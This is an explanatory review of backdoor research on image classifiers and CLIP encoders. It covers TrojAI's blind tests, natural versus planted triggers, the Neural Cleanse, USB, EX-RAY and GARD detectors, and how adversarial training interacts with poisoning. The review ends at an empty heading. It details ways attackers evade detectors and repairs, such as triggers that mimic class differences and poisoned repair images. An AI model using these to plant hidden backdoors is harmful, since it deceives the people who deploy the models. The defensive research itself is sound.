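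According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022), the models in the round used two convolutional architectures (ResNet50 and MobileNetV2) and one vision transformer. Each model had up to about 130 classes and zero, one, two or four triggers, which were polygons or whole-image colour filters. The training images were synthetic and drew on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The models had also undergone adversarial training of varying strength.

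The researchers wanted patches that an attacker could use in the same way as the planted polygons. In the original images, the polygon goes onto the scene before the software adds effects such as rain and fog. Gradients can't pass through some of these steps, so the researchers had to rework the process to optimize a patch while keeping the images essentially like the models' training images.

The team tried six kinds of patch. Three were squares in the top right corner of the background, with sides of 48, 32 and 16 pixels in a 256-by-256 image. The other three sat on the traffic sign and covered 50–75%, 35–50% or 5–15% of it. The smallest of these corresponds to the planted polygons. For each model and kind of patch, the team ran the optimization with five random seeds, picking a source class at random each time, and recorded the median and highest ASR. The patch had to make the model give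 signs of the source class the same wrong label.

The largest background patches nearly always had a high ASR, probably because the model classified the patch as the main sign in the picture. The smallest typically had a median ASR below 20%, though a few did much better. Small patches on the sign worked better on average than small ones in the background. For most patches, clean and poisoned models had similar results, with a slightly lower average ASR on the poisoned ones. But with medium and small patches on the sign, only the poisoned models had a long tail of very high success rates.

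To check whether optimization had rediscovered the planted triggers, the team compared the planted labels with those produced by small sign patches that had an ASR above 80% on poisoned models. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches produced that trigger's label, but when it had none, only 18% produced the label of any planted trigger in the model. Most of the rediscovered patches also looked like the original polygons. One sign patch reproduced the effect of a colour filter, so a patch can produce the planted label without looking like the trigger.

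The researchers then removed every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. They could do this only because they had a record of every planted trigger. The remaining patches looked much the same for clean and poisoned models, so poisoning had added a few strong triggers without making the models noticeably more or less vulnerable to other patches.

As controls, it replaced the optimized patches with plain black ones, random noise and pictures of a traffic sign the model had not learned. When placed in the background, black and noise patches had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign did far worse than an optimized patch. When placed on the sign, black patches worked best of the three, presumably because they hide part of it. At the smallest size, the ASR of noise and unfamiliar signs was almost always below 10%, while some black patches did better. Optimized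 patches had the highest ASR throughout, so covering part of the picture explains only some of their effect.

The team concludes that natural weaknesses are less severe than planted triggers, which it had designed to work almost 100% of the time. In support, it states that no small sign patch with the same source or target class as a planted trigger exceeded 80%. This can't be right as printed, because the team had just described patches above 80% that matched planted triggers. The sentence probably lacks a "not", but even with that correction it would be hard to reconcile with the other results, because most of the strong patches for source classes without a trigger led to labels that no planted trigger used. The sentence may refer to medians over the five seeds and the earlier figures to single patches. It is safer to conclude that small natural patches were usually less reliable than planted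 triggers, with no exact ceiling at 80%.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In 2022, Tao and colleagues wrote that natural triggers are often smaller than planted ones, so a normally trained model can be more vulnerable than a poisoned one. TrojAI found that natural triggers are weaker than planted ones. These claims conflict less than they appear to, because the first is about size and the second is about success rate.

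An attacker chooses the size of a planted trigger. The 48-by-48 patch could have been smaller, and other researchers have planted a backdoor in an ImageNet classifier with a single pixel. The natural patch in VGG16 came from a search that penalized size, but it was compared with a planted trigger that nobody had tried to shrink. Tao and colleagues kept the VGG16 example in 2024 but dropped the general claim about size from their list of findings.

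The VGG16 patch is also within the size range of TrojAI's background squares. It covers about 0.9% of the image, while the squares cover 0.4%, 1.6% and 3.5%. That puts it between the small square, which usually failed, and the medium one, which did only slightly worse than the large one.

Rendering probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. Tao and colleagues pasted their patches into finished image files, so every pixel reached the model exactly as computed. TrojAI's patches, like the toaster patch, had to work in changing scenes, and they also had to remain effective after further processing.

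Adversarial training may also have weakened TrojAI's patches. Tao and colleagues tested five ResNet50 models that other researchers had adversarially trained with increasing ℓ2 budgets. With the smaller budgets, natural patches within the size limit still had an ASR above 70%. With the largest budget, the search needed a patch far over the limit, but that model's clean accuracy was only 56.13%, against 75.80% for a normally trained one. Filter-like triggers followed no clear trend, with an ASR of 20% at a budget of 1 and 60% at a budget of 3. Mild adversarial training alone is therefore unlikely to explain TrojAI's results, and the defence in Round 11 targeted faint changes to the whole image, not patches.

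The datasets also differ. In ImageNet's photographs, the surroundings often help identify the object. TrojAI's software put signs on random street backgrounds, so the background was little help in identifying the sign. If natural triggers come from accidental patterns in the data, as Tao and colleagues believe, TrojAI's images should produce fewer of them, but neither study tested this.

The choice of source class should instead have made the task easier for the TrojAI patches, since each needed to work on images from only one class, while the VGG16 patch had to fool the model on images from all 1,000. In the CIFAR-10 results of Tao and colleagues, the best one-class patches did have a higher average ASR than the best all-class patches, 94.52% compared with 88.31%. But those averages use only the best result for each model. Over all the pairs of classes they tried, one-class patches generally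 did worse, because a model may separate a particular pair well. TrojAI picked its source classes at random and based much of its analysis on medians, so its results also reflect the difficult cases.

### Whether to call them trojans

The TrojAI team used the phrase "natural trojan" for a time but now prefers "natural vulnerability", because it thinks "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model. A model can be brittle or rely on a misleading feature without anyone having caused or exploited this. The team also considers the planted triggers in its experiment a different class of attack, and sees no reason to change which models it counts as clean when it scores detectors.

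Tao and colleagues take the opposite view because an attacker can exploit both kinds of trigger. In 2024 they changed "natural" backdoors to "inherent" backdoors, but this doesn't address the objection, which is to the word "backdoor". Their comparison with software doesn't settle the question in their favour either, because programmers call an accidental flaw a vulnerability and usually reserve "backdoor" for a way in that someone built on purpose. That is close to the distinction TrojAI wants to keep.

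A sticker that fools a camera system is dangerous to the system's owner whether or not anyone planted the weakness. But a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with a model needs to distinguish planted backdoors from those that arise in normal training, because by the broader definition, which includes both, all 56 models that Tao and colleagues downloaded have a backdoor.

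## Blind tests of backdoor detectors and their false alarms

Without a clean version of the model for comparison, a detector has to look for signs of a backdoor in the suspect model itself. Many detectors use trigger inversion, the same kind of search that found natural triggers in clean models. A detector that raised an alarm whenever this search succeeded would have flagged all 56 models that Tao and colleagues downloaded. Detectors that use trigger inversion therefore also need evidence that an attacker planted the trigger.

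In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, proposed the trigger's size as that sign. A planted trigger is a shortcut that takes images of every class to the target class. The smallest pattern that does this can't be larger than the trigger itself, which an attacker will want to keep small. To reach a class without a shortcut, a pattern has to override everything that marks an image as belonging to its own class, which should take a much larger change. In symbols:

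δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i

Here δ(i) is the size of the smallest pattern that sends images of all other classes to class i, t is the attacker's target class, and |T| is the size of the planted trigger. The first inequality holds whenever the trigger works on all images. The second is an assumption about clean classes, and the detector's false alarms come from cases where that assumption is wrong.

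### One patch search per class

Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as a possible target. It stamps a pattern Δ on the image x as a poisoner would, except that the values of the mask m can also lie between 0 and 1:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For class t, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimize:

E [ ℓ(t, f(x′)) ] + λ · |m|

The loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network f gives to class t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values. If every value is 0 or 1, |m| is the number of pixels the pattern covers. A larger λ produces a smaller pattern that may fail on more images, so the program adjusts λ as it runs to keep more than 99% of the images classified as t.

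Lowering this loss is the same as raising the log-probability of the target class, which is how Brown and colleagues made the toaster patch. They averaged over positions and angles and chose the patch's size themselves, whereas Neural Cleanse uses the same position in every image and makes the patch as small as it can. Neural Cleanse is otherwise an ordinary search for a targeted adversarial patch. If the patch can be any size, the search can find one for every class of every model, clean or poisoned, so the only sign of a backdoor is that one class needs an unusually small patch.

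Wang and colleagues distinguished backdoors from adversarial attacks on the grounds that an adversarial change to one image has no effect on others. That is roughly true of a PGD example, but by then researchers had already published universal perturbations and the adversarial patch, which work across many images.

### A ten-class example

To decide what counts as unusually small, Neural Cleanse compares each patch size with the median. It also takes the median of all the distances from that median, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a class with patch size s is:

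|s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The detector flags a class if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

Suppose the search returns these patch sizes, in pixels, for an invented model with ten classes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
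| Patch size | 47 | 55 | 41 | 62 | 51 | 12 | 58 | 45 | 54 | 49 |
| Distance from median | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 38 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Anomaly index | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The median size is 50 and the median distance is 5, so the denominator is 7.41. Class 5 is 38 pixels below the median and has an index of 5.1. If the detector used the mean and standard deviation, class 5 would be only about 2.7 standard deviations from the mean, because it lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation.

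With the other nine sizes unchanged, the detector flags class 5 whenever its patch is smaller than about 35 pixels. If nobody tampered with the model but class 5 has a simple distinguishing mark that a 30-pixel patch can imitate, the index is 2.7 and the detector raises a false alarm. If an attacker planted a trigger that needs at least 40 pixels to work, the index is 1.3 and the detector misses it.

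False alarms can also occur by chance. If patch sizes in clean models were independent and normally distributed, about 2.3% of classes would fall below the threshold. A clean model with ten classes would then be flagged about 20% of the time, and one with a hundred classes about 90% of the time. Real patch sizes don't closely fit these assumptions, and later tests found both much lower and much higher false alarm rates.

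### Results on six poisoned models

Wang and colleagues tested their detector on six poisoned models and their clean counterparts. Four of the poisoned models had a BadNets-style trigger, a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognition models from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, with triggers optimized to activate chosen neurons. The anomaly index was above 3 for every poisoned model and below 2 for every clean one. The detector also identified the correct target class for every poisoned model.

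In two of the poisoned models, however, the detector flagged other classes too. One was a face recognition model with 1,283 people, where it flagged 23 people besides the real target. Wang and colleagues don't see this as a problem, because it really is easier to push images into these classes than into the rest, and the user benefits from the warning. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know the model's weak points, but it means an alarm is evidence of vulnerability and not necessarily of tampering.

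The recovered patches did not reliably match the triggers the attacker had planted. On traffic signs, the recovered patch had a size of 14.7, close to the planted square's 16 pixels, and appeared in the same corner. In one of the models with an optimized trigger, the recovered patch had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, and appeared elsewhere in the image. The patch and the real trigger still both activated the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor. Wang and colleagues think that training a model to react to particular neurons also affects others, so a wider range of patterns can set off the backdoor.

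The method also assumes that the trigger works on images from every class. An attacker can restrict it to one source class, as TrojAI often did, and then there may be no small patch that works on the other classes. A detector can search each pair of source and target classes separately, but a ten-class model then requires 90 searches instead of 10, which gives natural triggers more chances to cause a false alarm.

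### Starting from a universal perturbation

Neural Cleanse starts each search from a random pattern. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, argue that such a search can end at a typical feature of the target class, such as an airplane's wings, and overlook the trigger. Their detector, USB, starts from a targeted universal perturbation instead. They computed it with a version of the 2016 algorithm in which each update moves an image into the target class, not just out of its own. USB then splits the perturbation into a mask and a pattern and refines both by minimizing:

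ℓ(t, f(x′)) − SSIM(x, x′) + |m|

SSIM measures how similar two images look, so the second term favours changes that are hard to see. The idea is that a universal perturbation will follow the planted shortcut, if there is one, and so need less change. In one model with a backdoor for class 0, the final pattern for that class had a size of 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other classes.

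Xu and colleagues compared USB with Neural Cleanse and TABOR, another detector based on trigger inversion. The table shows how many poisoned models each detector flagged.

| Models and planted trigger | Poisoned models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | USB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small square | 100 | 93 | 92 | 98 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, larger square | 45 | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, "latent" backdoor | 15 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
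| CIFAR-10, trigger that changes with the image | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 175 | 148 | 143 | 171 |

The paper's conclusion gives USB's total as 157 of 160, which doesn't match its tables. Of the 23 models that USB found and Neural Cleanse missed, 15 had a trigger that changes with the image. According to Xu and colleagues, Neural Cleanse hardly changed its random starting pattern on such models and mostly adjusted the mask, although its formula allows both to change.

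The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. Of 65 clean models, Neural Cleanse and USB flagged none and TABOR flagged one, so USB could not improve on Neural Cleanse. USB still relies on one class having an unusually small pattern.

USB needed 300 to 500 images, while the other two detectors used the whole training set. On the ImageNet models, USB took 267 seconds on average, compared with 1,154 for Neural Cleanse. Xu and colleagues suggest saving more time by computing the universal perturbations once and reusing them on similar models. But a perturbation computed on another model contains no information about the backdoor in the model being tested, so detection would depend entirely on the refinement step.

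### TrojAI's blind tests

In these experiments the researchers knew which models they had poisoned. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes a stricter test. For each round, a test team trained new clean and poisoned models. It published some, labelled as clean or poisoned, so that competing teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest secret. The competing teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the test team ran on the secret models in virtual machines with no network connection. This kept the competing teams from inspecting the secret models' behaviour or solving difficult cases by hand.

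A detector returns a probability that a model is poisoned. Detectors are scored partly on cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. A detector that always returns 50% scores 0.693, and the programme's goal was about half that. Another score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one, and guessing scores 0.5.

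Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A model that keeps getting one class wrong may be poisoned or just badly trained, and a patch that changes the label may be a trigger or an adversarial example. They write that "behaviorally, the two are very similar". The test team therefore tried to make its models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could, so that the planted responses would stand out.

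Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that the test team introduced adversarial training in round 3, after natural triggers had caused trouble for most teams in round 2. This tested more cleanly whether detectors find planted backdoors, but later scores may overstate how well detectors work on ordinary models, which developers seldom train to resist adversarial examples.

Trigger size was a poor guide in round 2. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a detector had to allow large patches to find them all. But some of the artificial traffic signs were nearly identical. One clean model had two classes of blue octagon that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, and a search for a trigger produced a patch resembling the second symbol on the first sign. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, a scanner called ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

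### Comparing a trigger with the differences between classes

Liu and colleagues developed EX-RAY to filter out such false alarms. It checks whether a trigger found by another scanner consists of features that normally distinguish the two classes. If a patch turns one octagon into the other by adding the second symbol, EX-RAY counts the patch as natural.

The comparison takes place in one of the network's inner layers. Let g(x) be the activations in that layer for image x, and let h be the rest of the network. For an image v of the source class V and an image w of the target class T, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask M over the layer's neurons that satisfies:

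h( (1 − M) · g(v) + M · g(w) ) = T

h( M · g(v) + (1 − M) · g(w) ) = V

In the first line, copying the masked activations from w into v makes the network output T. In the second, copying them from v into w makes it output V. The mask thus picks out the neurons that determine which of the two classes the network outputs. Liu and colleagues need both conditions because a patch can change the label by suppressing features of V without adding any of T, and the first condition alone can miss the suppressed features.

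EX-RAY computes one mask, M₁, from ordinary images of the two classes, and another, M₂, from source images with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

sum( min(M₁, M₂) ) > β × min( sum(M₁), sum(M₂) )

The threshold β is between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has five neurons and M₁ is (1, 0, 0.5, 1, 0). If M₂ is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0), the overlap is 2 and the smaller mask also adds up to 2, so the trigger counts as natural for any β. If M₂ is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), the overlap is 0 and the trigger counts as planted. A further check swaps the masks and tests whether each works in place of the other. If both do, the trigger also counts as natural.

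The next table shows how many models the scanners flagged with and without EX-RAY. In the TrojAI rounds, the poisoned models are those with polygon triggers.

| Scanner and models | Clean models flagged, alone | Clean, with EX-RAY | Poisoned models flagged, alone | Poisoned, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, round 2 | 332 of 552 | 73 | 180 of 252 | 127 |
| ABS, round 2 | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
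| ABS, round 3 | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| ABS, round 4 | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| ABS, ImageNet | 7 of 17 | 0 | 7 of 7 | 7 |

On its own, Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the clean models and 71% of the poisoned ones, so a flagged model was only slightly more likely to have a backdoor than the average model in the test (35% compared with 31%). Adding the EX-RAY filter raised the share of flagged models with a backdoor to 64%, but the combination missed half of the poisoned models. With ABS, the filter did better in round 2, removing 91% of the false alarms but also 22% of the correct detections.

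Neural Cleanse had no false alarms in the test by Xu and colleagues. Several differences could explain this. Their models classified photographs into ten distinct classes, whereas TrojAI's had to distinguish signs that could be nearly identical. Xu and colleagues also planted triggers that worked on all classes and gave Neural Cleanse the full training set. In TrojAI's round 2, detectors had only 10 to 20 clean images. In round 4 they had only 2 to 5, and ABS flagged 70% of the clean models, because a patch that works on so few images is easy to find. A false-alarm rate depends on the models and the available data as well as on the detector.

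EX-RAY failed to filter out a natural trigger when two classes were so alike that almost any disturbance could confuse them, because such a patch need not resemble either class. It also wrongly cleared a poisoned model whose trigger was a red polygon. The source and target signs differed mainly in whether their border was red or white, so the planted trigger looked like a real difference between the classes. The universal perturbations that some attackers plant as triggers could cause the same mistake, since they already push images towards the target class.

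An attacker can also try to cause false alarms. Liu and colleagues trained a poisoned model so that images with the trigger produced inner activations similar to those of the target class. EX-RAY with ABS still caught the model, but under the strongest workable version of the attack it also flagged 65% of 20 clean models. The attack lowered the poisoned model's accuracy from 89% to 82%, which a user might notice.

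Liu and colleagues also tried to repair five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models by training them to ignore the triggers a scanner had found. The average size of the smallest working patch rose from 19 to 97 pixels in the poisoned models, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy. If this holds more widely, how easily training removes a trigger could help an investigator judge whether it was planted. Ten models are too few to set a threshold, and Liu and colleagues offer the result only as an initial insight.

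### Clean models that fooled half the teams

Reese and colleagues also took each team's best submission and identified the clean models that at least half of these detectors flagged as poisoned. Such models made up 4 to 14% of the clean test models in nine of the first twelve rounds, though most of these rounds did not involve image classifiers. In the five image classification rounds, the counts were 7 of 50, 2 of 72, 11 of 144, 6 of 144 and 1 of 108, or about 5% overall.

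These percentages are not the detectors' false-alarm rates. In round 2, ABS alone flagged about 40% of the clean models in the published set, and most teams had an ROC-AUC below 0.80. Yet only 2 of the 72 secret clean models were misclassified by at least half the teams. This may be because the best submissions included good filters, or because the detectors made their mistakes on different models.

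The single case among 108 comes from Round 11, in which the programme optimized patches against clean and poisoned models. The programme concluded from that experiment that natural weaknesses did not seem to interfere with its scores. But Round 11 had almost no widely misjudged clean models, so the conclusion may not apply to rounds 1 and 3, which had many more.

Reese and colleagues looked for what the misjudged models had in common by comparing their training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same number of models. In round 4, only the strength of adversarial training stood out. Most of the misjudged models had been trained with the largest perturbation budget the test team used. Round 5, which used text models, showed the same tendency, but half of its misjudged models also shared one of the 11 training datasets. Strong adversarial training was one of the general trends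 across the rounds, though not in every round, and many models trained this way caused no false alarms.

This is awkward because the programme used adversarial training to make clean and poisoned models easier to tell apart. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because only six models in round 4 fooled half the teams, and checking many settings at a 95% threshold will sometimes produce a link by chance. ABS also flagged fewer clean models in round 3 than in round 2 at comparable patch sizes, which Liu and colleagues attribute to adversarial training. Adversarial training may remove many natural triggers while making some of the remaining models harder to judge. Testing this would require training the same models with different perturbation budgets and running the same detectors on them.

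### Patch searches on CLIP encoders

A detector can also correctly flag a backdoored model but name the wrong target class. InverTune, a recent defence for CLIP-type models, optimizes an adversarial patch, pastes it into many images and takes the most frequently predicted class as the attacker's target. It then reconstructs a trigger for that class and retrains the model to remove the backdoor. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether InverTune's method of identifying the target depends on the form of the planted trigger.

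The test used two CLIP encoders, both backdoored with "banana" as the target. The trigger was a small optimized patch for the first encoder and a perturbation spread over the whole image for the second, with all other settings the same. With InverTune's patch applied, the first encoder classified 76.34% of the ImageNet validation images as "banana". The second classified 72.95% as "screen" and hardly any as "banana". The second encoder's backdoor did work, since its trigger had an attack success rate of 93.77%, but the patch search found a different weakness.

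The two percentages are so close that a user who saw only these results would have no reason to trust one answer over the other. After InverTune repaired the model using the wrong target, "screen", the real trigger still succeeded 72.62% of the time. When Wang and colleagues gave InverTune the correct target, the rate fell to 3.45%.

The same problem occurred with BadVision, a published attack that uses a faint pattern across the whole image. The planted target was "mushroom", but InverTune chose "maraca". Its patch raised the share of images labelled "maraca" from 0.1% to 8.7%, and the share labelled "mushroom" only from 0.3% to 1.0%.

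In another experiment, Wang and colleagues optimized changes to 256 images, without searching for a target, to move the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value in any direction. They tried a faint perturbation of the whole image and a 32-by-32-pixel patch at the centre, and measured how much each changed the probability of the planted class. For BadVision, the whole-image perturbation raised it by 30.61 percentage points and the patch by 0.03. For BadCLIP, an attack with a 16-by-16-pixel trigger in the bottom right corner, the whole-image perturbation raised it by 0.11 points and the patch by 3.43. The patch therefore revealed a local backdoor even though it differed from the trigger in size and position.

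When the form of the change matched the trigger, the planted class gained more probability than any of the other 999 classes. With the wrong form, it ranked 218th for BadVision and 147th for BadCLIP. A user who didn't know the form would get two different top classes and still have to decide which, if either, an attacker had planted. Both encoders had backdoors, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly one class would stand out in a clean encoder.

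GARD, the defence that Wang and colleagues built on these results, does not require that decision. It repeatedly computes both kinds of change and trains the encoder to give altered images nearly the same output as the originals. With 20,000 clean images, it reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for all six attacks they tried, on both a transformer and a convolutional encoder. Without the patches, the BadCLIP trigger still succeeded 99.84% of the time, and without the global changes, BadVision's succeeded 36.63% of the time.

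The images used for the repair have to be clean. When Wang and colleagues added one image with the BadCLIP trigger and the attacker's label to the 20,000 repair images, the attack success rate after the repair was 19.03%. With two such images, it was 68.68%. Even a successful repair doesn't show whether the original encoder had a backdoor, because GARD applies the same training to any encoder and never identifies a trigger or a target.

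## Interaction experiments: how robustness training and backdoors affect each other

GARD removes backdoors by training a finished encoder to resist adversarial changes to clean images. People who train their own model on data that may contain poisoned images might hope that adversarial training protects them too, because a trigger is a change to the image and adversarial training teaches a model to keep its label when the image changes. Some researchers have tested this idea, and others have planted backdoors and measured how the model's adversarial examples change.

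### Adversarial training on poisoned images

In 2020, Weng, Lee and Wu, in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on poisoned data, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training based on PGD. They stamped a small pattern in the bottom right corner of images from the target class and left the labels correct. They deliberately left out the adversarial perturbation that Turner, Tsipras and Mądry had added before stamping in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. The results, in per cent, were:

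| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1 | 0 | 17.2 |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8 | 93.4 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3 | 48.9 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5 | 18.4 | 65.4 |

On all three datasets, adversarial training made the network more resistant to PGD and more vulnerable to the backdoor. The attacker also needed fewer poisoned images. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack success rate was 15.2% after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training.

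Weng and colleagues argue that adversarial training made their networks easier to backdoor because it changed which features the networks learned. They mapped which pixels most affected the predictions and found that the adversarially trained network relied more on features that people would also use. Ordinary training also picks up non-robust features, which predict the label in the data but which a small change to the image can reverse. Adversarial training discourages these, so the network depends more on robust features, including a visible trigger that appears only with the target class.

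One of their triggers, which removes the blue from a small region of the image, is only an apparent exception to this explanation. They describe it as non-robust, yet adversarial training raised its ASR on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Restoring the blue would usually take far more than the 8 brightness levels that PGD could change during training, so the trigger is robust relative to that budget, even if a person would hardly notice it.

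The correct labels probably matter too. In ordinary training, a network can recognize most of the poisoned images without the trigger. PGD makes the images harder to recognize at every training step but can't erase the trigger, so adversarial training may strengthen the attack without extra work by the attacker. Turner and colleagues had to perturb each poisoned image in advance to get a similar effect. Attackers who use false labels don't need this effect, since small visible triggers already reached an ASR of 100% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on ImageNet after ordinary training.

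NeurIPS, which published the paper, also recommended in its meta-review presenting the result more narrowly, as evidence that robust models rely on different features and therefore more readily pick up triggers that agree with the image's class.

Robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to backdoors don't always move in opposite directions. When Weng and colleagues added layers that filter noise inside the network, the adversarially trained MNIST network still classified 90.6% of PGD images correctly, and the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) was 20.8%, close to the 17.2% after ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the same layers without adversarial training raised the ASR from 64.1% to 99.6% and gave no protection against PGD.

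Adversarial training may also affect defences against backdoors. One defence, spectral signatures, removes training images that produce unusual activations in the network. At poisoning rates of 5%, 1% and 0.5%, 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the images it removed on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were poisoned. All the poisoned images were in a single class, one of ten of equal size, and made up 50%, 10% and 5% of it, so the defence did about as well as removing images from that class at random.

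A repair method based on Neural Cleanse, which recovers possible triggers and trains the model to ignore them, worked better on adversarially trained networks. It reduced the attack success rate of a complex trigger on CIFAR-10 to 1.2%, compared with 39.3% on an ordinary network. However, the ordinary network had been trained on falsely labelled images and the adversarially trained one on correctly labelled images, so the improvement may not come from adversarial training alone.

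### How the budget and the trigger change the result

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, varied the size and kind of perturbation used in training. When they capped the change to each pixel on CIFAR-10, their first results agreed with those of Weng and colleagues. The ASR of a small checkerboard trigger rose with the cap and was 100% at 12 brightness levels. At 16 levels it fell to nearly 0%, but clean accuracy was then only about 70%. Weng and colleagues had used 8 levels, within the range where a larger cap strengthens the backdoor.

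The kind of perturbation mattered even more. Spatial adversarial training distorts the checkerboard trigger by moving pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The next table compares spatial adversarial training with random distortions, and per-pixel adversarial training with random noise. The second trigger is the Hello Kitty cartoon blended over the whole image. All figures are percentages.

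| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Ordinary | 94.82 | 100.00 |
| Checkerboard | Spatial adversarial | 84.21 | 3.03 |
| Checkerboard | Random distortions | 83.68 | 44.98 |
| Cartoon | Ordinary | 94.50 | 98.47 |
| Cartoon | Per-pixel adversarial, 4 levels | 87.17 | 4.56 |
| Cartoon | Random noise | 86.92 | 56.86 |

The random changes reduced accuracy about as much as the adversarial ones but left much more of the backdoor in place. The protection therefore depends on using changes that mislead the model, not just on making the images less clear.

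Each method was much weaker against the other trigger. Spatial training reduced the cartoon's ASR only to about 80%, and per-pixel training with a moderate budget failed against the checkerboard. Per-pixel training likely failed because the 3-by-3 checkerboard has only nine pixels to change, whereas many small changes can add up against a pattern that covers the whole image.

A defender usually doesn't know the form of the trigger, so Gao and colleagues combined both kinds of training. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR from 97.24% to 2.44%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%. On CIFAR-100, the average ASR fell from 97.85% to 5.46% and clean accuracy from 75.89% to 56.18%, and one blended trigger still succeeded 22.88% of the time. Few users would accept a loss of nearly 20 points of accuracy unless they had good reason to suspect that their data was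 poisoned.

Gao and colleagues also designed an attack against a model with per-pixel adversarial training. They adjusted the poisoned images while repeatedly retraining a substitute model with the same adversarial training. The attack success rate stayed below 3% on the adversarially trained model, but it was only 48.68% even on a model without a defence. They suspect that the optimization problem was too hard for their method, so a better attack might still succeed.

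The journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* concludes that adversarial training with common perturbations works only against certain trigger patterns. This is compatible with the data of Weng and colleagues, who tested one kind of perturbation with correctly labelled triggers. The conclusion also fits TrojAI's models, many of which still had working polygon backdoors after adversarial training against faint changes. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper on attacks and defences, still describes a general trade-off between robustness and backdoor resistance, though it says only that robust models "may" become more vulnerable to backdoors.

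### Where a backdoored model's adversarial examples lead

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, ran untargeted adversarial attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, on clean and backdoored classifiers. On a clean CIFAR-10 model, the wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes. On models with a warping backdoor, more than 40% of the adversarial examples received the backdoor's target label, whichever of the ten classes the attacker had chosen as the target. An even spread over the nine wrong classes would give about 11%.

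The invented classifier shows how this can happen. Its 10,000 ordinary weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1, and the planted corner weight has a size of 5. Under an ℓ2 budget, the most effective change is proportional to the weights, so the corner pixel accounts for about 98% of the change's length, up from none before the edit. The attack brightens the corner pixel even if the attacker doesn't know about a trigger. If the budget instead caps the change to each pixel, the attack changes every pixel by the same amount, and the corner contributes less than 5% of the drop in the score.

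Mu and colleagues prove a related result for linear classifiers with a trigger P that is added to the image. They assume that the classifier separates clean images by a large margin. If r is the adversarial perturbation and r_P is the part of it that points along the trigger, their bound approaches this value as the margin grows:

|r_P| / |r| ≥ (√2 − 1) / √((√2 − 1)² + 1) ≈ 0.38

They conclude that the perturbation is very similar to the trigger, but the bound allows an angle of up to 67.5 degrees between them. Even at that angle, the two are far more aligned than chance would predict. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a random direction would typically have only about 2% of its length along the trigger.

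They report the same drift for other datasets and several kinds of trigger. They also report that adversarial examples from the backdoored model had features closer to those of triggered images than adversarial examples from the clean model did. They take this as a sign that the backdoored model's adversarial examples and triggered images activate the same neurons, although similar features alone don't establish that.

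Results were less consistent in the GARD tests of CLIP encoders, where an adversarial change noticeably raised the probability of the planted class only when the change and the trigger were both local or both spread over the whole image. These results don't directly contradict those from CIFAR-10 classifiers, which differ from CLIP encoders in many ways, but they make it unsafe to assume that every adversarial attack will point to the target class. A concentration of predictions on one label doesn't prove tampering either, since universal perturbations also made a clean GoogLeNet give most images one of a few dominant labels.

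### Repairing a model with its own adversarial examples

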